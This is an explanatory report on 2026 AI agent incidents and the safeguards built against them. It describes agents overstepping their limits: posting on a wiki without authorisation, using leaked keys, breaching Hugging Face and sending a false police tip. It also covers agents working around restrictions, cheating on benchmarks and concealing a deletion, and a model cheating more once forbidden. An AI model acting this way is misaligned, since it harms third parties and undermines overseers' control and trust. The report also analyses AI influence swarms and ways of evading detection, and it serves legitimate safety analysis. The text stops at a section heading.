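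The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself, which Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting researcher at King's College London, called a hacking attempt. OpenAI disputed that description. The agents kept posting after the moderator had started deleting their pages, when it was plain that their posts were unwelcome. Nolan reports that they also fetched public crime statistics from an FBI site using access keys that strangers had left exposed.

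The word "spam" describes the effect on the moderator better than it describes the messages. Spammers usually want people to read an advertisement or follow a link, but these agents were writing to other agents, and human readers were only a danger to them. Measures against false information would not have helped, because the messages had no audience to mislead except whoever saw the copied administrator's name. The usual defences against spam, such as compulsory registration and limits on how fast an account can post, could have reduced the damage, but a volunteer would have to install them on a site that had needed almost no protection for ten years. "Unauthorised use of someone else's site" is a less dramatic label than "spam" or "false information" and covers more of what happened.

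The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 was much closer to an ordinary security breach, because OpenAI's agents entered a company's systems without permission. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the events of 7 to 13 July. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the terms of the review and excluded other incidents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. Their main message board held over 70,000 messages and files, about four times as many as the researchers counted on the wiki. Companies have an established routine for such breaches, and OpenAI says it followed one by immediately starting to work with Hugging Face and telling the public the next day.

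### How outsiders found the messages

The Hugging Face attack prompted researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen to look for other traces of agents on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, to suggest kinds of websites where agents might be able to leave messages, then searched for examples. They found DseWiki in late August.

Several clues pointed to OpenAI. About half of the agents had names suggesting a connection with the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees had visited the site afterwards. The employees' visits were the strongest clue, because an impostor could have chosen the names and Microsoft has many other customers. OpenAI later confirmed the agents were its own. The researchers still had only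 the posts to work from, without the agents' internal reasoning, which OpenAI has.

The researchers published their data, and others began finding more sites within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that by 10 September, a volunteer group he belongs to had traced likely activity to at least 14 sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 new sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Cornelißen says the investigators used different methods and were still searching.

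Most of these finds consist of a few posts, and Axios notes that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. Reuters could not verify every claim, but everyone it spoke to agreed there were more than ten. The search worked because the agents had written in public and repeated themselves. Agents that used private accounts or varied their wording would be much harder to find.

### What OpenAI knew and how it replied

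Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki "weeks" before the story appeared on 4 September. Based on the site's logs, someone at the company may have known earlier. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI. If those visits led to the halt on 22 June, at least one employee knew more than ten weeks before the public did. OpenAI could also have ended the exercise for another reason, and it has not said when it found out.

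Four people told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look into a wider pattern of such activity but met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison found a cover-up hard to understand because the evidence was already public on dozens of websites.

OpenAI first replied that it had acted in good faith by working with outside experts and disclosing relevant incidents. It explained more fully the next day, in a statement that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI said it had classed the wiki as misalignment, meaning that an AI system fails to follow human intentions, and considered it similar to examples it had already published. It had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because it affected the security of other organisations. OpenAI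 added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

This explains why the two cases went through different procedures, and OpenAI had published early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. But a wiki's owner could not learn from a general finding in a research document who had filled the wiki with messages. OpenAI also did not need an industry standard to write to Leitner. The classification was based on what the behaviour revealed about the model and did not take into account the people who had to clean up.

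The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but would not say when. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the deadlines in the EU code OpenAI signed do not cover this kind of event. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary set of rules, along with six reports of other unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. A few days earlier, Larsen had told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the wiki incident "immediately", and that future reports should come faster and contain much more detail.

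## The false police tip and the limits of written instructions

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. Its instructions did not rule out submitting forms, so it had no restriction to get around, unlike OpenAI's agents when they posted on DseWiki. Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October.

### What the model sent

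Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small, fast models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes it as particularly effective at coding and using a computer. In the test, it had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. On a shop's page, it might have sorted the products by price.

One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send police information about unsolved killings. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" in the form and claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website did not describe the killer. The model also asked police to contact it but left the name and contact fields empty.

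The tip seems to have done little damage. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) adds that it never reached the Real-Time Crime Center for vetting. Even if it had, investigators would have had no suspect to look for and nobody to call back. An invented description and a working email address would have made the tip harder to dismiss, and could have cast suspicion on a real person.

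Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The tip's vague wording fits that explanation. But the people who run a tip line can't tell a made-up example from a real witness's tip, and police objected that the model had presented the tip "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide".

Police found no sign of a breach. The form accepted text from a stranger, as its owners intended. They could require a name or an account, but some witnesses to a killing will only come forward anonymously. The spam check was therefore the only remaining safeguard, and police have not said why it caught this message. The empty contact fields may have helped flag it, although a genuine anonymous tip would have them too.

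### The gap in the instructions

Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. Most of these actions are easy to recognise on a page, such as filling in a password or going through a checkout. Deciding whether a submission is destructive requires judging its consequences. A false tip deletes no files and damages no computer, so a model could easily read "destructive" as not covering it.

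Anyone who writes a list of forbidden actions has to think of the harmful ones in advance. Purchases and passwords come to mind because they appear on so many sites. A form for reporting what you know about a murder is much less likely to come to mind, but a test that uses random pages can include almost any form on the internet.

The alternative is to forbid everything by default and list what the agent may do. Security engineers call this list an allowlist, and a list of forbidden actions a blocklist. Using an allowlist follows the principle of least privilege.

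If a list of forbidden actions omits a harmful one, the agent can still take it, perhaps without anyone noticing, and Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September. Operators usually notice quickly when a list of permitted actions omits a useful one, because the agent can't finish its work.

### Both kinds of rule for a booking agent

Suppose someone wants an agent to book appointments with a dentist, a garage and a hairdresser through their websites. Anthropic's instructions wouldn't work without changes, because booking forms ask for a name and phone number, and the ban on personal data would stop every booking. The operator could adapt the list or write permissions instead:

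- **Forbidden list:** Do not create accounts, pay for anything, cancel other people's appointments or submit anything destructive. Do not enter personal data other than the client's name and phone number.
- **Permission list:** You may read any web page. You may submit the booking forms of the client's dentist, garage and hairdresser, once each, giving the client's name and phone number, a time and a reason for the visit. You may not do anything else.

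The table assumes that the agent follows whichever list it has, and reads "destructive" as narrowly as Claude Haiku 4.5 apparently did.

| What the agent might do | Effect | Forbidden list | Permission list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send police an invented tip | Harmful | Allows | Stops |
| Post a false review of a garage | Harmful | Allows | Stops |
| Book six dental appointments and use one | Harmful | Allows | Stops |
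| Cancel a stranger's appointment to free a slot | Harmful | Stops | Stops |
| Invent severe pain to get an earlier appointment | Harmful | Allows | Allows |
| Join the dentist's waiting list | Useful | Allows | Stops |
| Ask the dentist about insurance through a contact form | Useful | Allows | Stops |
| Try another dentist when the usual one is full | Useful | Allows | Stops |
| Open an account that the hairdresser requires | Useful | Stops | Stops |

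The operator could keep adding bans to the forbidden list and still miss a harmful action. Banning form submissions, the obvious fix, would have prevented the Philadelphia tip, but it would also leave this agent unable to book anything. A ban on contacting the police would be narrower, but the agent could still send a false report to a tax office or a child protection service.

The permission list works better because it limits where and how often the agent can submit something. But the agent can still invent severe pain, because "reason for the visit" is a permitted field and the list can't verify the answer. The operator could replace free text with a fixed choice, such as "check-up". This would prevent the agent from lying about the client's teeth, but also from explaining that the client really was in pain.

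The permission list also blocks three useful actions that the forbidden list allows. The client could approve these one at a time, by adding a second dentist for example, but frequent requests encourage people to approve without reading. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent read freely and require permission only for submissions, which are what usually reach other people. (Even reading can have side effects on some sites, as OpenAI's agents showed on the German wiki.)

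Anthropic could not have approved each site in advance, because the test used randomly chosen pages. It could still have limited the model to low-risk actions, such as searching and sorting, and had it stop before submitting any other form. The test would then have left out some kinds of task, mainly those that send a message to a real person.

### Rules that a model can ignore

Either list can be a passage in the prompt or a check in the software around the model. A prompt works only if the model obeys it. Kouremetis (2026) tested this in *Every Model Cheats* by giving 22 models a set of 23 cybersecurity exercises under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. Four models cheated more when told not to.

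Clear bans are therefore worth writing, but they don't guarantee compliance. The models in this experiment broke rules that covered their actions, whereas no rule covered the tip Claude Haiku 4.5 sent. A written list of permitted actions would cover such cases, though a model could disobey that too. Kouremetis tested only bans, so the figures don't show whether models follow permissions more reliably.

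Software outside the model can deal with both problems by refusing to send a form to any address the operator has not approved. The software first has to recognise a submission, which is hard on many sites but fairly easy for the booking agent, because the agent needs only three known forms.

### Other activity on government websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers cases in which Claude ran commands on an outside server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its web-fetching tool. Some involved federal, state or local government sites. Fortune also reports that a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, identifies them as 20 incomplete visa applications to the State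 Department, though the other coverage does not confirm this. Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal effects.

*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI had made a similar disclosure two weeks earlier. Its agents had accessed public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways, but OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC credentials or changed SEC data. Transluce, an AI research lab, separately found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. The department found no effect on its systems.

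Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. The company is changing Claude's training to make misbehaviour less likely. Training a model to give up sooner could help in cases like the data that required a fee, but it probably would not have prevented the false police tip, because the model met no obstacle on that page.

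### Turning off the internet

Anthropic first shut down the automated test and, according to police, added a validation step for future tests. It then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". It has moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. Anthropic notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests either.

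A model without an internet connection can't reach a police form even if it misreads or ignores its instructions, and nobody has to foresee which forms exist. Removing the connection is therefore more dependable than either kind of written rule, but it also prevents evaluators from learning anything from real websites.

Some of that loss is practical. A stored copy of a page keeps its text and layout, but a search box or booking calendar normally needs a server to respond. Testers can build substitute servers for a few sites, but not for a random sample of the internet, where an agent is likely to meet a form that nobody thought about. The police form would have been easy to imitate, since it only had to accept a message. A copy could have recorded the same false tip without sending it to anyone.

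An artificial setting can also change how a model behaves. Willison (2025) quotes Claude Haiku 4.5's system card on earlier tests in which Anthropic had placed the model in invented situations where it could commit blackmail or frame someone for a crime. The model often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic decided not to report the full results because it didn't trust them to reflect how the model would behave in a real situation of that kind.

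Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model more careful. Mythos 5 released its malicious package after convincing itself that the real internet was simulated. An offline test could therefore make a model look safer than it is, if the model behaves well for the testers, or more dangerous, if it does things it would avoid if it thought other people could get hurt.

AISI accepted this uncertainty in return for safety in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Other language models simulated the whole scenario, including the results of everything the agent tried, so AISI could switch off the developer's cyber classifiers and watch the agent attempt attacks that never touched a real system. But GPT-6 Astra often doubts simulated results, as it did in the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues.

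Anthropic hopes to reconnect its evaluations, and has built software that blocked every case in its report in the company's tests. That is a reasonable minimum, but those tests covered only behaviour Anthropic already knew about. The police tip happened because nobody had anticipated it, so a better test would use cases the software's designers had not seen.

Turning off the internet in evaluations also has no effect on agents doing real work. One of the cases involving paid data happened during a researcher's statistics project. Anthropic is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment, but its customers' agents need the web to book appointments or send enquiries. For customers' agents, Anthropic has to rely on training, permissions and monitoring, and it acknowledges that alignment training alone is not yet enough.

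### What cheating rates show about publishing

Conrad Stosz of Transluce welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for credible outside checks. One such check is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It includes a benchmark for reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut to appear successful without doing the task properly.

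In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

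For each of the 25 scenarios, Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which a model cheated, then averages the results. The scores below come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the launch.

| Model | Developer | Average cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
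| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so an operator's choice of model can make a large difference. The developer's name is a poor predictor of a model's rate, since the rates of Google DeepMind's three models differ widely.

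The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on cyber tasks in July 2026 and all five cheated. A score of 0.8% on Gray Swan's scenarios therefore does not guarantee equally good behaviour on other tasks.

The average is especially hard to interpret for publishing. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as the two Claude models. If that scenario involved posting on somebody else's website, the model would be a bad choice for an agent with a browser, but the average would not show this. An operator would need separate results for each scenario, and some scenarios would have to give the agent a chance to publish.

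A cheating score may also not reflect what happened in Philadelphia. NIST distinguishes cheating on evaluations from a model's willingness to follow the letter of its instructions while violating their spirit. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to perform an example task on the page and did so. It doesn't appear to have taken a shortcut, and the people harmed had nothing to do with the test.

Unverified user reports point to a similar distinction. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents and sorts them with a language model, which can give one complaint several labels. The model labelled 217 as reward hacking and 73 as unauthorised communication. These counts can't show how often either happens, because nobody knows how many agents ran without a complaint. But they count unauthorised communication separately, unlike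 Gray Swan's overall cheating rate.

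## Influence campaigns that use AI and the measures built against them

On 8 October 2026, the day before Anthropic disclosed the false tip to the Philadelphia police, OpenAI reported two influence operations, one run from Russia and one from Iran. Influence operations are coordinated attempts to shift public opinion while hiding who is responsible. The operators of these two intended to deceive, whereas nobody set out to deceive the police. Most information-integrity measures are meant to counter such operations, so they should work better here than they did against Rathbun or the false tip.

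### The research centre and the seven journalists

OpenAI's report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, is named after the organisations and people that the operators invented. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes the Social Research Center, which Russian operators ran and which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. They recruited local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for and who wrote much of the published research. The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Its operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

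But the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In one report, they claimed to have emailed schools in Lima, Peru, in May 2026, posing as the regional education authority and telling the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) links to a Peruvian news story about one such event. A Polish article about the event then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's supporters from entry. The event seems to have happened, but the claim that the email caused it comes from the operators, who also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

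The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. One person could write that many, six or seven a month, without AI. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI mattered because it made the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which received few likes, views or replies.

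OpenAI rates such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far material spreads, but not whether it changes anyone's mind. Material that stays within a few online communities gets a low rating, material that reaches the news media gets a 4, and material that a prominent person amplifies gets a 5. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports ratings of 5 for the Russian operation, 4 for the Iranian articles and 2 for the Iranian comments.

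### Banning accounts

OpenAI banned the accounts behind both campaigns. A developer can ban accounts without anyone else's cooperation, but it needs evidence from its own service, such as prompts and connection records. The Russians' reports to their superiors gave OpenAI unusually good evidence. Linvill said that using AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught".

A ban takes away the operators' tool, but removing what they have already published is up to the outlets. According to NPR, the website Middle East Monitor had published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists and later took down their author pages. Posts by another were still up in the community section of Daily Kos, a US political site, where anyone can post without review.

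Operators can also switch models. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) that some already use different models at different stages of their work. Rathbun's operator did the same with an agent. OpenAI says it shared information about both campaigns with the authorities, but another AI company can act on a warning only if the operators become its customers.

### Detecting false accounts that work together

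Social media platforms look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. Suppose 1,000 links about a conflict are circulating and two accounts each share ten of them. If both choose at random, they will have 0.1 links in common on average, so eight in common would be strong evidence that one person or program controls both accounts. Detectors also have to allow for popular links, which many unconnected people share, and they can compare the wording, images and timing of posts.

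Platforms hold the most useful data for detecting influence campaigns, including where each account logs in from. Outside researchers usually see only public posts, and a campaign that uses several platforms may look harmless on each one. The platforms therefore have to share data with each other or with researchers.

This method suits the Iranian comments, which the operators produced in batches, much better than the articles, because the invented journalists wrote to editors by email and no platform saw all the pitches. It would also have worked poorly against the Social Research Center, where real employees did real research. In both cases the deception was about who was behind the work. An editor could have checked a new writer's references, and a school in Lima could have phoned the education authority on a number it already had.

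### What the labelling laws require

The EU and China both require labels on some AI-generated content. The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who put an AI system on the market or into service, from deployers, who use one under their own authority. A deployer is roughly equivalent to an agent's operator. China's rules are in its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued in March 2025.

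| Rule | Who must act | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Provider | Design systems that interact with people to disclose that they are AI | 2 August 2026 |
| EU, Article 50(2) | Provider | Put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| EU, Article 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
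| China, Articles 4 and 5 | AI service | Add visible labels to certain content, and hidden labels to file metadata | 1 September 2025 |
| China, Article 6 | Platform | Check for labels and mark posts as confirmed, possible or suspected AI content | 1 September 2025 |
| China, Article 10 | User | Declare AI-generated content when publishing it | 1 September 2025 |

A package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 set the later date for older systems, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The marking duty therefore covers both old and new systems from 2 December 2026.

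The EU's exceptions cover much of what the Iranian campaign did. Article 50(2) exempts AI that helps with standard editing or does not substantially change the text it receives, which may cover the polishing. Article 50(4) exempts text that has had human review or editorial control if someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An outlet that edited one of these articles in good faith could probably publish it without a label. The research by the Russian centre's staff needed no label either, because people wrote it.

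Covert operators also have a strong incentive to ignore a duty to disclose. The marks that providers must add are more promising because they don't depend on the operator's honesty, but an outlet or platform has to check for them. Rewriting a text can remove a mark, and an operator can choose a model that adds none. Even from a perfect label, readers would have learned only that AI had helped write the articles, which would have been propaganda without AI too. Kovalchuk (2026) similarly concludes in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that the law as a whole can improve transparency and accountability but can't by itself deal with foreign interference or political division.

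### Whether the laws reach text posted by an agent

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act to agents that can interact with people, such as social media bots and coding agents. Such an agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will interact with people should design it to disclose this wherever interaction is reasonably likely. The agent Rathbun presented itself as an AI but hid its operator's identity, so it would have met only half of this standard. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

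Article 50(1) covers interaction, which the Commission describes as a two-way exchange. A reply under a pull request fits that description better than a blog post does. Article 50(4) is more relevant to blog posts. It makes the deployer responsible for disclosure and covers text only on matters of public interest. Article 2(10) exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from deployers' duties. Rathbun's operator, who called the agent a "social experiment", might have qualified for this exemption.

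Article 50 applies to free software, but providers of free components that are not complete AI systems are exempt. OpenClaw supplies a harness without a model, so lawyers could argue over whether it is a complete system or a component. Platforms that only carry other people's content are not deployers. The European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve labels and marks, but the AI Act does not require it.

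China gives platforms a larger role. Its rules have no special provision for agents, so the duty to declare presumably falls on the person whose account the agent uses. Hidden labels help little with agents' posts, because they are stored in a file's metadata and text in a comment box has no file. For such text, the platform has to rely on the user's declaration or look for other signs of AI. Article 9 of the rules also allows an AI service to supply content without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must keep a record of the user for at least six months, which could help investigators trace a post that the platform missed.

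### Signed records of origin

A record of origin shows where a file came from and how people have edited it. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains it. A camera or editing program computes a short fingerprint of the file, adds details such as the time and tools used, and signs the result with a private key. If someone later changes the file, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one. Agents can sign their web requests with the same kind of cryptography.

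Readers benefit only if the device or program creates the record, every site along the way preserves it, and the last one displays it. Many sites discard this kind of data when they process an upload, and a screenshot creates a new file without it.

The fake leaked documents show a deeper limitation of signed records, which can prove that a genuine file is genuine but expose a fake only if readers expect every genuine file to have one. Genuine leaks usually don't, because a record could identify the source. If an education authority signed all its official messages, an unsigned one would look suspicious to schools that knew to check. The Iranian articles would have passed such a check easily, because an outlet could truthfully sign a statement that it had published the article on a certain date, even though the journalist did not exist.

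### When no person directs the accounts

People planned both of these campaigns and used ChatGPT to help. Some operators are already automating more of the routine work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a paper in the journal *Science*, consider what would happen if agents took over the rest. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

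- keep lasting identities and memories
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adapt to people's reactions as they happen
- need little human oversight
- can work across several platforms

Such a swarm would weaken the signals that platforms use to find fake accounts. In the earlier example, agents could each be told to support the same side but choose their own links, so the overlap in links between any two accounts would fall towards the level expected by chance. The agents could also write in different styles and post at different times, as the AISI agent behind "Lena Brandt" planned to do with its two accounts.

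Companies would also have one less signal for deciding which accounts to ban, because a swarm would not need to write progress reports for a boss. Such reports helped expose the Russian operators. If the swarm used a company's model, the company could still notice thousands of related requests, but if it used an open-weight model on its operator's own computers, no developer would see the requests.

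Some signals would remain. Schroeder and colleagues suggest looking for groups of accounts whose arguments shift in the same direction over time, even when their wording differs. But members of a genuine protest movement also start making the same argument at about the same time. Suppose a million accounts are discussing an election and 1,000 of them belong to a swarm. A detector that catches 90% of the swarm and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 agents and 9,990 people. Only about one in twelve flagged accounts would be an agent, so a platform that suspended every flagged account would mostly silence real voters.

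Requiring people to prove they are human would avoid some of this guesswork. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, that criminals can hijack verified accounts, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may depend on anonymity. They suggest letting verified users post anonymously and reverifying them periodically in case someone has hijacked their accounts. They accept that no defence will be foolproof and aim to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover.

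They also propose targeting the business of selling influence, for example by denying advertising revenue to content that swarms spread. That measure could apply to campaigns whether or not a person directs them. OpenAI thought the Iranian activity looked like the work of a company hired to run a campaign, but could not identify the company.

### Evidence about swarms

Schroeder and Badji (2026) write in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, although the necessary components are improving quickly and becoming easier to obtain. OpenAI's agents on DseWiki coordinated, apparently without anyone intending it, but they made little effort to resemble independent people.

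The evidence on persuasion is stronger, although it concerns single conversations. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, which the *Science* paper cites, talking with a language model about a conspiracy theory people believed reduced their belief in it by about 20% on average. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the model was arguing against false beliefs, so the result doesn't show that a concealed agent could spread false beliefs equally well.

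University of Zurich researchers came closer to a real campaign when they secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum called Change My View between late 2024 and early 2025. People on the forum post an opinion, invite objections and award a point to anyone who changes their mind. The AI accounts left more than 1,000 comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers' draft paper, the accounts earned points three to six times as often as human commenters. After the forum's moderators complained, the researchers decided not to publish the paper.

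Unlike most people scrolling through social media, the forum's members had asked for opposing arguments, and a point does not show a lasting change of opinion. A researcher also checked each comment before it went up. The experiment therefore supports the claim that undisclosed AI accounts can persuade people, but it did not test whether many such accounts could coordinate without supervision.

### Whether text or an audience is the harder thing to get

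Sceptics argue that propagandists have always had enough text but lack readers who will notice and trust it. OpenAI reported its first takedowns in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) and found that its services had not significantly increased any operation's audience. Ben Nimmo, who investigated those operations for OpenAI, said in a story carried by LAist that propagandists with content still need "distribution systems to land it in front of people" in a credible way. *Cheap Tricks*, a report by Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, also found that some operations relying on mass-produced AI content get minimal engagement.

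The best-known campaign from before generative AI had the same problem. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to its posts. The study that Schroeder and colleagues cite found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They caution that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that the cost and speed of human labour limited it.

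The Iranian campaign's operators used the same AI for comments and articles, so the two can usefully be compared. The comments came from accounts that nobody had reason to follow, and hardly anyone responded. The articles appeared in outlets that already had audiences, one with nearly two million Facebook followers. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and it finds that those that get material into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

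This comparison has weaknesses. The Breakout Scale rates material higher if it appears in the news media, so the articles were bound to score above the comments however many people read them. A follower count is also a poor measure of how many people opened an article. Still, the lack of likes and replies is direct evidence that producing more comments did not bring the operators an audience.

The sceptics are probably right about campaigns that only use AI to post more, but their argument is weaker where AI helps an operator gain access to an audience. Linvill told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write articles that legitimate outlets would accept. A swarm of AI agents could attempt something similar on social media by posing as ordinary members of a community for months before promoting anything.

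Distribution also matters less when the target is one person or office. The email to schools in Lima could work even if only a few head teachers believed it, and "Lena Brandt" had to convince only one maintainer.

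## Withholding models and filtering requests that could help attackers

OpenAI banned the Russian and Iranian accounts only after their operators had used ChatGPT for months. Developers can also act before anyone misuses a model. They can train it to refuse certain requests, block those requests with a classifier, allow them only from vetted users, or keep the model off the market. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used these methods to make it harder for people to break into computer systems with AI. That June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two new models from foreign nationals, and the company switched them off for everyone.

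### The restricted release in April

By April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws that could let an intruder into a system) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of those flaws). According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company warned that the model might be used in cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences. On 7 April, Anthropic offered the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a new group that included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card, its report on a model's abilities and risks, without also selling the model.

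In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) described Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model similar to one already on sale. He supported restricting it because it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Software makers could check each reported flaw themselves, which matters because calling a product too dangerous to sell is also good publicity.

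Glasswing's members could repair their software before outsiders had access to the model. Everyone else had to wait for those repairs to reach them and could not use the model to examine their own code.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched the next version under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which its announcement describes as the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters on requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, while Glasswing's members received Mythos 5 with the hacking filters lifted. The public had waited about two months for a general release, which Anthropic said in the announcement it had held back until its safeguards were strong enough.

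| Date in 2026 | Who could use these models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Glasswing members (Mythos Preview) |
| 9 June | Everyone (Fable 5) and Glasswing members (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | No customers (Fable 5 or Mythos 5) |
| 26 June | Organisations on a government list (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | Everyone (Fable 5) and a set of approved organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 9 November | Everyone (Fable 5.2) and organisations that pass a check on their security or biomedical work (Mythos 5.2) |

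### The government's demand in June

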